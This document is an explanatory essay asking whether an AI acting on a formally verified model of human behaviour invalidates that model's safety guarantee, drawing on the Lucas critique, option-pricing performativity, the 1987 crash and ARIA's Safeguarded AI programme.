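# Whether an AI that acts on a verified model of society makes the model false by acting

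## What is a verified social model, and what does its guarantee cover?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals under which developers would let a powerful AI system act only after producing a mathematical proof, checkable by computer, that its actions will stay within agreed limits. The proof needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs would affect the world. The world model for a system that steers a satellite is mostly physics, but the model for a system that sets prices, lends money or allocates hospital beds has to describe how people behave, because the system's effects depend on what people do. A verified social model is a world model of human behaviour or institutions that someone has checked well enough for a safety proof to rest on it.

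People can find out what a system does and change their behaviour in response. Economists call one version of this problem the Lucas critique, the argument that relations estimated under one policy may not hold under another. An AI that acts on a verified social model could cause the same kind of change, and the proof would then be valid only for society as it was before people responded. How serious this is depends on what the proof claims.

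### A proof with a condition attached

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the architecture, which requires a safety specification and a verifier alongside the world model. The specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. For a self-driving car, it might require the chance of a collision per trip to stay below some number. The verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. Ideally this is a formal proof, but if nobody can find one, a bound on the probability of failure may have to do. The AI itself can remain a black box because the guarantee concerns what it does rather than how it was trained.

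The verifier examines either a single output or the AI's policy, which is the rule the AI uses to choose actions based on what it observes. People and firms have policies too. For example, a shop might refund any purchase within 30 days if the customer has a receipt. The shop assistant checks the date and the receipt, and the rule determines whether the customer gets a refund.

Write M for the world model, π for the AI's policy and φ for the specification. The verifier establishes

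M, π ⊨ φ

In words, φ holds in every course of events that M allows when the AI follows π. To apply this result to the real world, we must also assume that what actually happens when the AI follows π is one of those courses of events. The proof does not establish this assumption. If the assumption is true, real events meet the specification. If it is false, the outcome may be harmless or disastrous, and the proof does not show which.

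Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is safe relative to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With daily steps, an ε of one in a thousand guarantees safety over a year with a probability of about 69%, and an ε of one in ten thousand raises this to about 96%. These figures depend on a correct bound for ε. An engineer can usually estimate the error in a model of a valve before connecting the controller, because the valve will keep working the same way afterwards. But an error rate measured on people before the AI starts acting may not hold afterwards, because they may behave differently once they are dealing with the AI.

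Under the framework's definition, the world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that bear on the specification, and should err on the side of covering too much where feasible. People's adaptation to the AI is one of those effects, so a model that holds human behaviour fixed doesn't meet the definition. Pointing to a proof based on such a model is therefore not enough to refute the framework. It is uncertain, though, whether anyone can build the model the definition requires.

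Dalrymple and colleagues use an example of adaptation to argue against relying on road tests. A test car that drives a million miles without intervention looks safe, but human drivers may get used to autonomous cars and start driving more aggressively around them, and then the safety estimate may no longer hold. The example applies equally to a proof whose model has drivers behaving as they did last year. The proof's one advantage over the road test is that its assumption about drivers is written down, so someone can challenge it.

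### How much rigour a model of people allows

The same paper ranks approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would give if it succeeded.

| Level | What serves as the world model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit; assumptions about the world stay buried in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A machine-learned model that generates probabilistic causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to particular models that people have made |
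| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that human experts in the field have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | No model at all; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

A single system can mix levels. According to the paper, developers may want to treat their sensors at level 5, but they will not be able to treat social phenomena as rigorously.

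Engineers write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for human users or the world economy. The alternatives are to have language models write the model as a probabilistic program, or to have a learning system infer a distribution over theories from data. They expect such methods to reach level 2 or 3 on the scale, and possibly level 4 with further checks. It is hard to see what level 4 would involve for a housing market, since someone would have to show that a model of buyers' decisions is a sound abstraction of physics. A "verified social model" is therefore something like level 3 at best, which means that experts have read the causal model and found no fault with it, based on what they know of how people have behaved so far.

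Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to human inspection, and they point out that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose instead that the model give a set of possible behaviours for each person, without assigning probabilities to them, and they require safety for all of them.

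They reply to the broader complaint that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if the world can be modeled accurately. They add that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model merely makes explicit. The second point is fair, but the first is only a partial answer, because a model good enough for an AI to plan with need not be one that a human expert can audit.

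A learned model can predict well and still not support a safety claim. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026), a research fellow at the University of York, argues that current world models are good at learning regularities and anticipating what comes next, but often leave out the operating assumptions, causal dependencies and limits that a safety claim needs. A system may learn that poor visibility is associated with collisions without representing what would happen if visibility were made worse. A model of people has the same gap when it is used to predict what they would do under an untried policy.

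### Responses, reflexivity and prices

The response function is this relation between the policy in force and how people behave under it. In the shop example, if customers have a week to return goods, most of what they return is faulty. If they have a year, some will wear a coat all winter and return it in spring. The response function covers every return window the shop might choose, but if the window has always been 30 days, the shop's sales records only show how customers behave under that one. A model could fit those records perfectly and still be useless for deciding whether to allow a year.

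Reflexivity means that a social system depends on the beliefs, forecasts and policies about it. If a newspaper predicts a petrol shortage, drivers fill their tanks early and the pumps run dry, even though there was enough petrol for an ordinary week. Weather forecasts, by contrast, don't affect the rain. A prediction can also make itself false, as when a traffic app recommends a side street because it is quiet, and enough drivers take it to make it busy.

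A price-taker can ignore all of this because it is too small for its actions to noticeably change prices or other people's behaviour. Someone buying a loaf of bread is a price-taker, but a supermarket chain buying a large part of the national wheat harvest is not. An AI that trades as a price-taker can safely use a model checked against a market without the AI in it, at least as far as its own influence is concerned, while a larger AI needs the response function.

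### Where defenders would use it

Nora Ammann and other defenders of guaranteed-safe AI have answered critics by limiting the scope of the claim. They recommend the approach for domains that science already understands well and where chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as managing electrical grids, supply chains, and research and development. They do not recommend it for building safe chatbots, or for problems that depend on individual people's actions in ways that do not average out. They hope that many narrow applications would together cover a wide range of problems.

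The averaging test is sensible but harder to pass than it looks. If the electricity use of each of a million households varies independently around its mean with a standard deviation of one kilowatt, the total has a standard deviation of only one megawatt, because independent variations mostly cancel out (the law of large numbers). For n households with standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ between any two of them, the standard deviation of the total is σ√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)). With a correlation of just 0.01, it rises from one megawatt to about a hundred.

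A policy that everyone can see can easily produce that sort of correlation. Suppose the AI announces a cheap tariff from midnight, and owners of electric cars set their chargers accordingly. Demand jumps at midnight, and adding more households does not smooth it, because they all respond to the tariff in the same way. So an electrical grid may well pass the test while the AI only matches generators to demand that its actions don't affect, and fail once the AI also sets the prices. Similarly, a supply chain may pass while the AI only moves boxes, and fail once it also deals with buyers, who may order more than they need if they expect the system to ration them. Whether an application is in scope therefore depends on what the AI controls and who can react to it, rather than on the industry.

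In the January 2026 draft *AI and World Models*, Robert Worden of the Active Inference Institute argues that nobody can form a tractable theory of how a large neural network will behave, so safety has to come from an outer guardrail that can veto its outputs. To veto harmful outputs, the guardrail needs a model that forecasts their consequences. Many of those consequences fall on people and institutions, so a guardrail that models only the physical world will let through harms it cannot represent.

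Worden holds that the missing part is hard to supply because theories in history, psychology and economics generally lack all the features of a good theory in natural science. Such a theory has a fairly precise domain of validity, as Newtonian dynamics has at speeds well below that of light, and it accounts for a lot of data with few assumptions. With a few exceptions, it also makes predictions and can quantify its own uncertainty. Worden calls a world model with the required social scope "a daunting research challenge", but he suggests using existing social theories with suitably broad probabilities attached. The guardrail would then be more conservative and would block some actions because their effects on people are too uncertain.

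Worden makes a sweeping judgement of the social sciences without examining particular theories. Parts of economics and epidemiology would fare better than others. His complaint also differs from the problem of adaptation. He worries that social theories predict poorly, but a theory could predict people's behaviour very well until an AI starts using it.

Still, Worden and the defenders disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that nobody can currently offer high assurance about individual human conduct. The defenders conclude that one should choose applications where individual conduct averages out. Worden is talking about guardrails for general-purpose systems, whose users can ask for anything, so developers cannot choose a convenient domain. The defenders' argument therefore still applies to a verified controller for a water pump, but not to a verified adviser to a finance ministry.

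### What ARIA has funded

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has backed the approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its first director was David Dalrymple, the framework paper's lead author. In its original thesis of early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper", a verified check between the system and the world. In its call for proposals, ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for a first phase with ten teams and planned a second phase worth £8.4 million. Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

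The programme changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He had planned to fund a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning side of the workflow, but now thought many of the needed capabilities would soon arrive anyway. ARIA stopped the selection of the team shortly before applications closed. Instead, it broadened the mathematical toolkit from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and auditable systems of several AI agents. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

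ARIA then dropped the second phase of applications as well. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's overview, explains that the phase was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface, but that progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. Ammann took over as director and Dalrymple became technical advisor.

In the second programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million once set aside for machine learning into tooling and puts cybersecurity first. She also judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. None of the stated reasons concerns the difficulty of modelling people, so it would be a mistake to read the changes as a judgement on social models.

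The thesis lists energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials as candidates for decision support or autonomous control with quantitative assurances. It places macroeconomic modelling and epidemiology under scientific modelling, where "the goal is not certified autonomy" and verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model has no contradictions, but it can still be wrong about what people will do, so a safety proof that rested on consistency alone would provide very little assurance.

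Current funding reflects the new priorities. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. According to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, a further call for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs opened on 4 September 2026. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's published project lists contain no verified model of any social system. The theory page of its *Safeguarded AI* programme lists 22 projects, seven of them already closed, on tools for writing world models down, such as modelling languages, logics and proof certificates. An earlier page lists six sociotechnical projects. One of these, "Field Building for Better Formal Models of Society", led by Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute, is meant to get a field started, as its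 title suggests.

The nearest thing to an application is SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and is now working with industrial partners to build and test AI tools for the sector. ARIA reports no safety proof that depends on how buyers and suppliers would respond to the system. These lists cover only one funder's work, so someone elsewhere may have built such a model. But they include no case in which people had the chance to adapt to an AI with a safety proof, so evidence on adaptation has to come from markets and central banks, where large actors have used models of other people for decades.

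## How can acting on a true model make it false?

A model of people can be correct when an expert checks it and wrong a year later because an AI acted on it. An imaginary country with a banking problem shows how.

Every bank in the country holds 12 units of cash, and in a crisis its customers withdraw 16. The government asks an AI to make sure the banks can pay. The AI proposes a rescue fund that gives each bank 5 units in a crisis, and the verifier proves this is enough, because 12 + 5 = 17. The government sets up the fund and announces it.

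Cash earns a bank almost nothing, so banks hold it mainly in case of heavy withdrawals. A bank that can count on the fund needs less cash of its own and can lend some of it out. Suppose each bank cuts its cash by 0.6 units for every unit the fund offers it. If the fund offers 5 units, each bank cuts its cash from 12 units to 9. When the crisis comes, each bank has 9 + 5 = 14 units, 2 short of the 16 it needs.

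The proof contains no error. The banks held 12 units when the AI checked, and 12 + 5 exceeds 16. But they held 12 because there was no fund. Their response function is 12 − 0.6f, where f is the size of the fund, and the AI used the value at f = 0 to judge a fund of 5.

The fund still does some good, since each bank would have been 4 units short without it, but the guarantee was that there would be no shortfall. Whether that guarantee fails depends on how much the banks cut in response to the fund. The proof left a margin of one unit, so the guarantee would have held if the banks had cut up to 0.2 units for each unit of the fund. If they cut more than one unit for each unit of the fund, they would enter the crisis with less money than if the fund had never existed.

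### Lucas's argument

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made the general version of this point. Economists had built large systems of equations to forecast output, prices and employment, and they used the same equations to compare policies. In Lucas's notation, the economy follows

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here yₜ is the state of the economy in period t, xₜ is whatever the government controls, such as tax rates, and εₜ is random noise. The function F and its parameters θ describe how people behave, and economists estimate them from past data. To compare two policies, an economist puts each policy's series of x into the equation and compares the results.

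This works only if F and θ stay the same when the policy changes, and Lucas argued that they generally don't. F and θ summarise people's decisions, such as how much to save and when to invest. Those decisions depend on people's expectations, which depend on the policy in force. Once a new policy has changed those expectations, the economist's F and θ describe how people behaved under the old policy.

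Better data would not solve the problem. Lucas made clear that he meant the gap between the truth before a policy change and the truth after it, not the gap between an estimated model and the truth before the change. An economist who knew the old F and θ perfectly would still mispredict the effects of the new policy.

One of Lucas's cases is the Phillips curve, the pattern in which high inflation accompanies high output and low unemployment. The main economic models of the time implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas showed how the pattern could arise even if higher inflation could not permanently lower unemployment.

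Imagine many separate markets. A seller wants to produce more when her own price rises relative to other prices, but not when all prices rise together. She sees her own price immediately and has to guess the general price level. Let p be the general level (in logarithms), p̄ the level people expected, and p + z the price in her market, where z is a local fluctuation. When her price is higher than she expected, she attributes a share s of the surprise to local conditions and the rest to general inflation. The best share to use is

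s = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of local fluctuations and σ² is the variance of the general price level around its expected value. She raises her output by β times the part she thinks is local. Averaging over all the markets gives

y = y* + sβ(p − p̄)

where y* is normal output. Output is therefore above normal only when prices are higher than people expected. If inflation has averaged g per year for a long time and people expect this to continue, the equation becomes

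y = y* + sβ(inflation − g)

Suppose sβ is 0.5 and g is 2%. In years when inflation happens to reach 4%, output is 1% above normal. A statistician who fits a line to the records will correctly find this relation. The government then decides to run inflation at 4% every year, hoping to keep output 1% above normal. People come to expect 4%, so g rises to 4% and output returns to normal. Inflation of 2% would now put output 1% below normal.

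The slope can change too. If the new policy makes prices more erratic, σ² rises and sellers attribute more of any price rise to general inflation. If σ² starts out equal to τ² and then triples, s falls from one half to one quarter, so surprise inflation has half its old effect on output.

Lucas accepted that the models of his day were good at short-term forecasting, but he thought this was no reason to trust them on policy. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and largely ignored data from before 1947. If an equation's predictions had recently been too high, they lowered its intercept. These practices keep short-term forecasts accurate as people's behaviour drifts, but they don't help predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. An auditor who approves a social model because it has predicted well so far is relying on the same kind of record.

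### When the failure occurs

The AI's action makes its model false in this way only if four conditions hold at once. The rescue fund meets all four. If any one had been missing, either the fund would have covered the crisis or the verifier would have rejected it.

1. The action matters to the people in the model. Suppose the fund pays the depositors but leaves the bank's owners with nothing, just as a bank failure would. The owners gain nothing by relying on the fund, so they keep their 12 units of cash.
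2. People know the policy or can infer it. If no bank has heard of the fund, they all hold 12 units and the fund works in its first crisis. After that, they can work out that it exists.
3. People can adapt. If the law makes banks hold 12 units until a crisis, or if the crisis comes the day after the announcement, the cash is still there.
4. Someone fitted the model before the policy existed. If the fund had been running for years, the records would show banks holding 9 units. The verifier would find that 9 + 5 is less than 16 and reject the fund.

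Lucas expected people to adapt slowly in most cases, so the old relations would hold for some time under a new policy. He thought economists could assess tax rules well if the rules were stable and widely understood. He was less hopeful about policies that people misunderstand, because economists can't work out how people will respond to them and have no reason to trust the old relations either. So confusion about the AI's policy isn't enough to restore the guarantee.

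The model's builders could also include society's response to the AI's actions from the start. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that predictions can match outcomes on average even when they influence those outcomes.

Even if all four conditions hold, the outcome may be safe. People may respond too weakly to use up the safety margin, or in a way that makes things safer.

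Ordinary model error is a different problem. If the AI records 12 units when the banks hold 10, the fund will also fall short, because 10 + 5 = 15. But that model was false before the fund existed, and a more careful count would have corrected it. Even a careful count of the banks' cash before the announcement could not have shown that they would hold 9 units afterwards.

A large actor can also affect its surroundings without anyone responding to its policy. Suppose the fund raises its money just before the crisis by selling bonds to the public. Buyers pay from their bank accounts, which drains 2 units of cash from each bank, and the total is again 10 + 5 = 15. Nobody has changed how they make decisions, since savers would have bought the same bonds from another seller at the same interest rate. The old F and θ could predict this drain if they covered the bond market. A price-taker's trades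 are too small to cause this problem.

### Does individual behaviour average out?

Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI recommend it for problems where individual people's actions average out. Suppose the country has 400 banks, each bank's cash varies independently around 12 with a standard deviation of 2, and the fund can move money between banks, so only the average matters. The standard deviation of the average is 2/√400 = 0.1. With the fund's 5 units, the average is 17, which is ten standard deviations above what customers will withdraw, so the guarantee looks extremely safe.

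Then the government announces the fund. If bank i cuts its cash by kᵢ for each unit of the fund, it will hold

cᵢ = 12 − kᵢf + eᵢ

where eᵢ is the bank's own random deviation. Averaging over all the banks gives

c̄ = 12 − k̄f + ē

With more banks, ē gets closer to zero, but k̄ gets closer to the typical response, which is 0.6. If every bank cuts 0.6 for each unit, the average with the fund is 14, and the standard deviation is still 0.1. The banks are then twenty standard deviations short, and adding more banks makes the shortfall more certain. The average would fall just as far if half of the banks ignored the fund and the other half cut 1.2 for each unit.

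Checking in advance whether the banks move together would not have helped, because their deviations were independent before the fund existed. The correlation between any two banks was zero, so the application passed the averaging test. Similarly, in Lucas's derivation, the local fluctuations z cancel out over many markets, but the surprise in the general price level remains because every seller faces it.

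Averaging protects the guarantee if the banks' responses cancel out, for example because as many banks add cash as cut it. But a policy that makes cash less useful to one bank will usually make it less useful to the others.

### Drivers around self-driving cars

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers becoming more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them, which would be a common shift of this kind. Their source is *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 998 drivers in China and South Korea. The drivers reported a greater intention to bully automated vehicles than to bully other human drivers. Men and younger drivers reported a greater intention to drive aggressively.

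The survey measured drivers' intentions rather than their behaviour on the road, and it did not follow them as they gained experience. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, provides some evidence about experience in *How do other road users react to self-driving vehicles?*, which reports that cyclists who had already dealt with a self-driving shuttle were more positive about it but less inclined to give way to it.

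In a seminar at TU Delft, Liu (2022) considered whether the apparent bullying of autonomous cars comes from people who drive aggressively around everyone. A model fitted to ordinary traffic would already include those people, so it would become inaccurate only if drivers treated autonomous cars differently.

In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) used recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars to test whether human drivers leave a different gap when they cut in front of a self-driving car. They compared 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo with 3,172 in front of human drivers. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. Among cases with similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres. About 68% of the drivers who cut in front of the Waymo left less than 10 metres, compared with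 52% of those who cut in front of human drivers. A safety proof based on human traffic would therefore underestimate how often drivers cut in this close to a self-driving car.

For very short gaps, such a proof would err in the other direction, because only 9.1% of the gaps in front of the Waymo were under 5 metres, compared with 14.4% in front of human drivers. The cars cutting in were also typically faster than the car behind them, so many of the gaps were already widening. Whether the drivers' behaviour breaks a guarantee depends on which gaps the specification forbids.

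It is also unclear why the gaps differ. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers exploit the Waymo's caution, while others trust its brakes. They also note that the Waymo keeps a longer distance from the car ahead, which may make room for these cut-ins. If the longer distance is the whole explanation, the difference is a direct effect of how the Waymo drives, and the other drivers need not have learned anything about it.

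### How large is the effect in practice?

Lucas calculated that the effect could be large for the investment tax credit, a tax cut for firms that buy equipment. Governments may offer it in a recession to get firms to buy sooner. Earlier estimates had treated the credit as permanent, but a firm that expects it to end soon has more reason to buy now.

Lucas considered a credit that switches on and off at random. If it is off this year, it will be on next year with probability q, and if it is on, it will stay on with probability p. Switching it on raises the amount of capital that firms want by an amount proportional to

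1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

where r is the cost of capital and δ is the rate at which equipment wears out. Lucas used r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15. For a credit that firms never expected but believe to be permanent (q near 0, p near 1), the expression is about 0.29. For one that is off for five years on average and then on for a single year (q = 0.2, p = 0), it is 1.31, about 4.5 times as large. If the credit comes and goes almost every year, the ratio is about 7. Lucas thought that the 4.5 would probably be somewhat smaller in a model with more realistic delays.

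The historical evidence is much less clear. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence for his critique. They also tested the critique on the demand for money in the United Kingdom and found that, contrary to Lucas, the relation stayed stable while the processes behind it changed.

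Estrella and Fuhrer, two economists at the Federal Reserve, compared how stable models were across changes in monetary policy. Some models that included people's expectations, as Lucas had recommended, appeared less stable than simpler models based on past data. According to Lubik and Surico's *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (2006), a 2005 study by Glenn Rudebusch also suggested that the Lucas critique matters little in practice.

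Other economists have found substantial effects. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, studied Britain from 1857 to 1987 and the United States from 1892 to 1987. They found that the relation between wages and prices shifted considerably when the pattern of inflation changed. The two main shifts came during very large changes of policy, in 1914, when countries abandoned the gold standard, and in the late 1960s, as the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates broke down.

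In October 1979, the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker began fighting inflation much more aggressively. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found that this change had little direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but a substantial effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. The difference may arise because bond traders can change their prices within minutes, while many wages stay fixed for a year or more. If so, an AI's model will fail much sooner when the AI deals with traders than when it deals with employers.

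Lubik and Surico argue that many of the negative results come from weak tests. A common test compares a relation before and after a policy change, on the assumption that the random noise is equally large in both periods. They simulated an American economy in which the central bank starts to respond more strongly to inflation, as the Federal Reserve did around 1980. The noise shrank when the relation changed, and the test often missed the change. When they corrected for this, they found that the relation had changed in both the simulated data and actual American data. They also found that short data series tend to hide such changes, as Jesper Lindé had found in 2001. The simulation has Lucas's argument built in, so only the result from actual data supports the argument, and that result concerns a single policy change.

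On this evidence, ordinary policy changes often leave existing relations roughly intact, but very large changes may not. Dalrymple and colleagues advise readers to assume that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations, so an AI's policy may well be a very large change.

An economist who wants a reasonable forecast can often accept this uncertainty, but a safety proof requires an upper limit on how strongly people will respond. Suppose a study of earlier rescue funds estimates that banks cut their cash by 0.1 units for each unit of a fund, with a standard error of 0.2. The study would report no statistically significant response, but the true figure could easily be 0.3, and the guarantee fails above 0.2.

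## What happened when pricing models reshaped financial markets?

Finance is a good place to see what happens to a model when people use it, because traders have acted on published mathematical models since the 1970s and markets record prices minute by minute. The best-known of these models, which is used to price options, became more accurate as traders adopted it. After the stock market crash of October 1987, when many investors were following a selling rule based on the same theory, the model no longer fit option prices well.

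### Pricing an option by copying it

A call option gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a set price (the strike price) on or before a set date, and a put option gives the right to sell it on the same terms. In 1973, Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a way to calculate what an option is worth, and the first modern options exchange opened in Chicago that year.

Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 120 or 90 tomorrow. A call option with a strike price of 105 will pay 15 if the share rises and nothing if it falls. A trader can get the same payoffs without the option by borrowing 45 for a day at negligible interest, adding 5 of her own and buying half a share. If the share rises, her half is worth 60, and she has 15 left after repaying the loan. If it falls, her half is worth 45, which exactly repays the loan.

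Her half share and her loan form a replicating portfolio. It costs her 5, so the option should also cost 5. If someone offers 7 for the option, she can sell it, spend 5 on the portfolio and keep 2 whatever happens.

A real share can take more than two prices, so the Black-Scholes-Merton model divides time into infinitely short steps and has the trader adjust her holding at each one. This works only if the price moves without jumps. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, lists other assumptions typical of such models, including that trading costs nothing, that traders can borrow and lend at the same interest rate, and that they are price-takers, meaning they can buy and sell at the current price without changing it.

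If the share in the example drops to 70 overnight, the trader's half share is worth 35 and she is 10 short of repaying her loan, even though the option she was copying would have cost her nothing more. If she copies so many options that her own purchases push up the share price, each copy costs more than 5.

Finance theorists knew that their assumptions were unrealistic. Their usual defence came from the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1953 that people should judge a theory by its predictions, not the realism of its assumptions. The economist Paul Samuelson replied that factual inaccuracy is always a fault in a theory, even if some inaccuracies are worse than others. Friedman's test is particularly risky for a safety proof, because a model that predicts well while few people use it can predict badly once many do. For example, the price-taker assumption, that a trader's own trades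 don't move prices, can be true of one trader but fail when a thousand traders do the same thing.

### When using a model makes it fit better

MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, argues that financial economics changed markets as well as analysing them. He calls this performativity and distinguishes several kinds.

| Term | Meaning | Example from option pricing |
|---|---|---|
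| Generic performativity | People in the market use the model | Traders look up the model's prices |
| Effective performativity | Their use of the model changes what happens | More people trade options because they trust the prices |
| Barnesian performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes | The change makes the market more like the model | Option prices move towards the model's prices |
| Counterperformativity | The change makes the market less like the model | Trading based on the model causes price jumps that the model rules out |

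Option prices before 1987 are MacKenzie's main case of Barnesian performativity. According to the CFA Institute's book review *Do Economists Make Markets*, he cites studies indicating that the model corrected an earlier, systematic overpricing of options, and reports that prices came to match the model more closely. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, attribute the match to market changes that made the model's assumptions more accurate and to traders' use of the model for arbitrage, which means profiting from a difference between two prices that ought to agree. When a trader sells an overpriced option at 7 and buys assets that replicate it for 5, the sale helps push the option's price down towards 5.

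The better fit does not by itself show that the model caused it. Perhaps the formula was right about what options are worth, and traders would have reached the same prices anyway as trading became cheaper and more competitive. MacKenzie rejects the "crude claim" that any option formula would have made itself true if people with enough authority had proposed it, as Healy (2006) notes in *MacKenzie's Engine*. A formula that priced the option in the example at 2 would have ruined anyone who sold options at that price and paid 5 to copy them. The model could move prices closer to its predictions because it was already roughly right about the cost of copying an option.

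Organizations and Markets' *Pomo Periscope VI* (2006) makes a different complaint, that "counterperformativity" is a convenient label for any prediction that turns out false. That criticism would be fair if a bad fit were enough to justify the label. But MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* reserves the word for cases where using the model creates the conditions that contradict it, as distinct from a routine misfire, in which the market simply fails to behave as the model describes. Anyone who applies the label therefore needs evidence about what caused the failure.

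A trader can run the standard option-pricing formula backwards from an option's price to find its implied volatility, which is how much the asset's price would have to vary to justify what people pay for the option. If the model is right, options on the same asset with the same expiry date should all have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike price. This was roughly true of options on American share indices before the crash of October 1987. Since then, options that pay out only after a large fall have had higher implied volatilities than the others. This pattern, the volatility skew, means that buyers pay more for protection against a crash than the standard model can explain. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* records that risk managers changed how they valued options after the crash.

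An auditor who compared the model with market prices in 1986 would have found good agreement, but one who repeated the comparison in 1988 would not. The skew alone doesn't establish counterperformativity, because the crash may only have reminded traders that prices can jump, which had always been true. The case is much stronger if trading based on the theory helped cause the crash.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

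An investor with a large portfolio of shares can limit her losses by buying a put option on it. In the 1980s, many pension funds and other institutions instead copied the effect of such an option with a strategy called portfolio insurance. Computer models calculated how much of the portfolio to hold in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market. The rule was to sell shares when the market fell and buy them when it rose.

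*A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2006) explains that most insurers sold stock-index futures, contracts that gain or lose value with a share index, rather than the shares themselves. Futures were cheaper to trade, and many insurers had no authority to trade their clients' shares. Insurers also ran their models only from time to time and traded in batches, so their trading was already some way from the continuous trading that the theory assumed.

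A simple calculation shows why the rule can work for one fund and fail for many. Suppose each insured fund sells $10 million of futures whenever the market falls by 1%, and every $10 billion of sales lowers the market by another 1%. With n funds, a 1% fall causes sales that lower the market by a further n/1000 of 1%, which causes more sales, and so on. An initial fall of d becomes

d / (1 − n/1000)

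With one fund, an initial fall of 3% becomes 3.003%, so the fund can safely ignore its own effect. With 500 funds the fall becomes 6%, and with 900 it becomes 30%. At 1,000 funds, selling keeps causing more selling until other investors buy. The funds follow the same rule in every case, and none of them needs to be large.

On 12 October 1987, the *Wall Street Journal* reported concerns that portfolio insurance could turn a decline into a rout. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by more than 9% in the week ending Friday 16 October. After this fall, portfolio insurers had still sold less than their models required. Some institutions anticipated the remaining sales and tried to sell first.

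On Monday 19 October, the S&P 500 fell by about 20% and its futures by 29%. Options on a similar index had implied an annual volatility of about 25%, or about 1.6% a day, so the index fell by more than twelve standard deviations. Carlson gives figures from the Brady Commission, the presidential task force that investigated the crash. Portfolio insurers made roughly 40% of that day's futures sales, excluding sales by market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell all day. The ten largest sellers accounted for half of the non-market-maker volume, and many provided portfolio insurance. One large institution sold $1.1 billion of shares in thirteen blocks.

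*Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* (Rubinstein, 1988) found that most insurance programmes stayed above the minimum returns they had promised, although many performed worse than planned. The crash had removed two conditions they relied on, low trading costs and continuous prices. Rubinstein had helped found a leading portfolio insurance firm, so he was not a neutral judge. If he was right, the insurers mostly kept their promise to their clients, though their selling may have hurt everyone else. That outcome would count as a success under a safety proof whose specification covered only the clients.

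### Did the insurers cause the crash?

Regulators disagreed from the start about the role of portfolio insurance in the crash. According to Carlson, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the American stock market, thought that it had made trading worse. The insurers' sales were fast and concentrated, and other investors were less willing to buy because they couldn't tell how many more sales were coming. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures were traded, agreed that the insurers had contributed significantly to the selling but found that this did not explain the size of the crash. The acting head of the futures regulator went further, reporting that the trading patterns in its data did not match the theory that insurance and arbitrage between shares and futures had driven prices down in a spiral.

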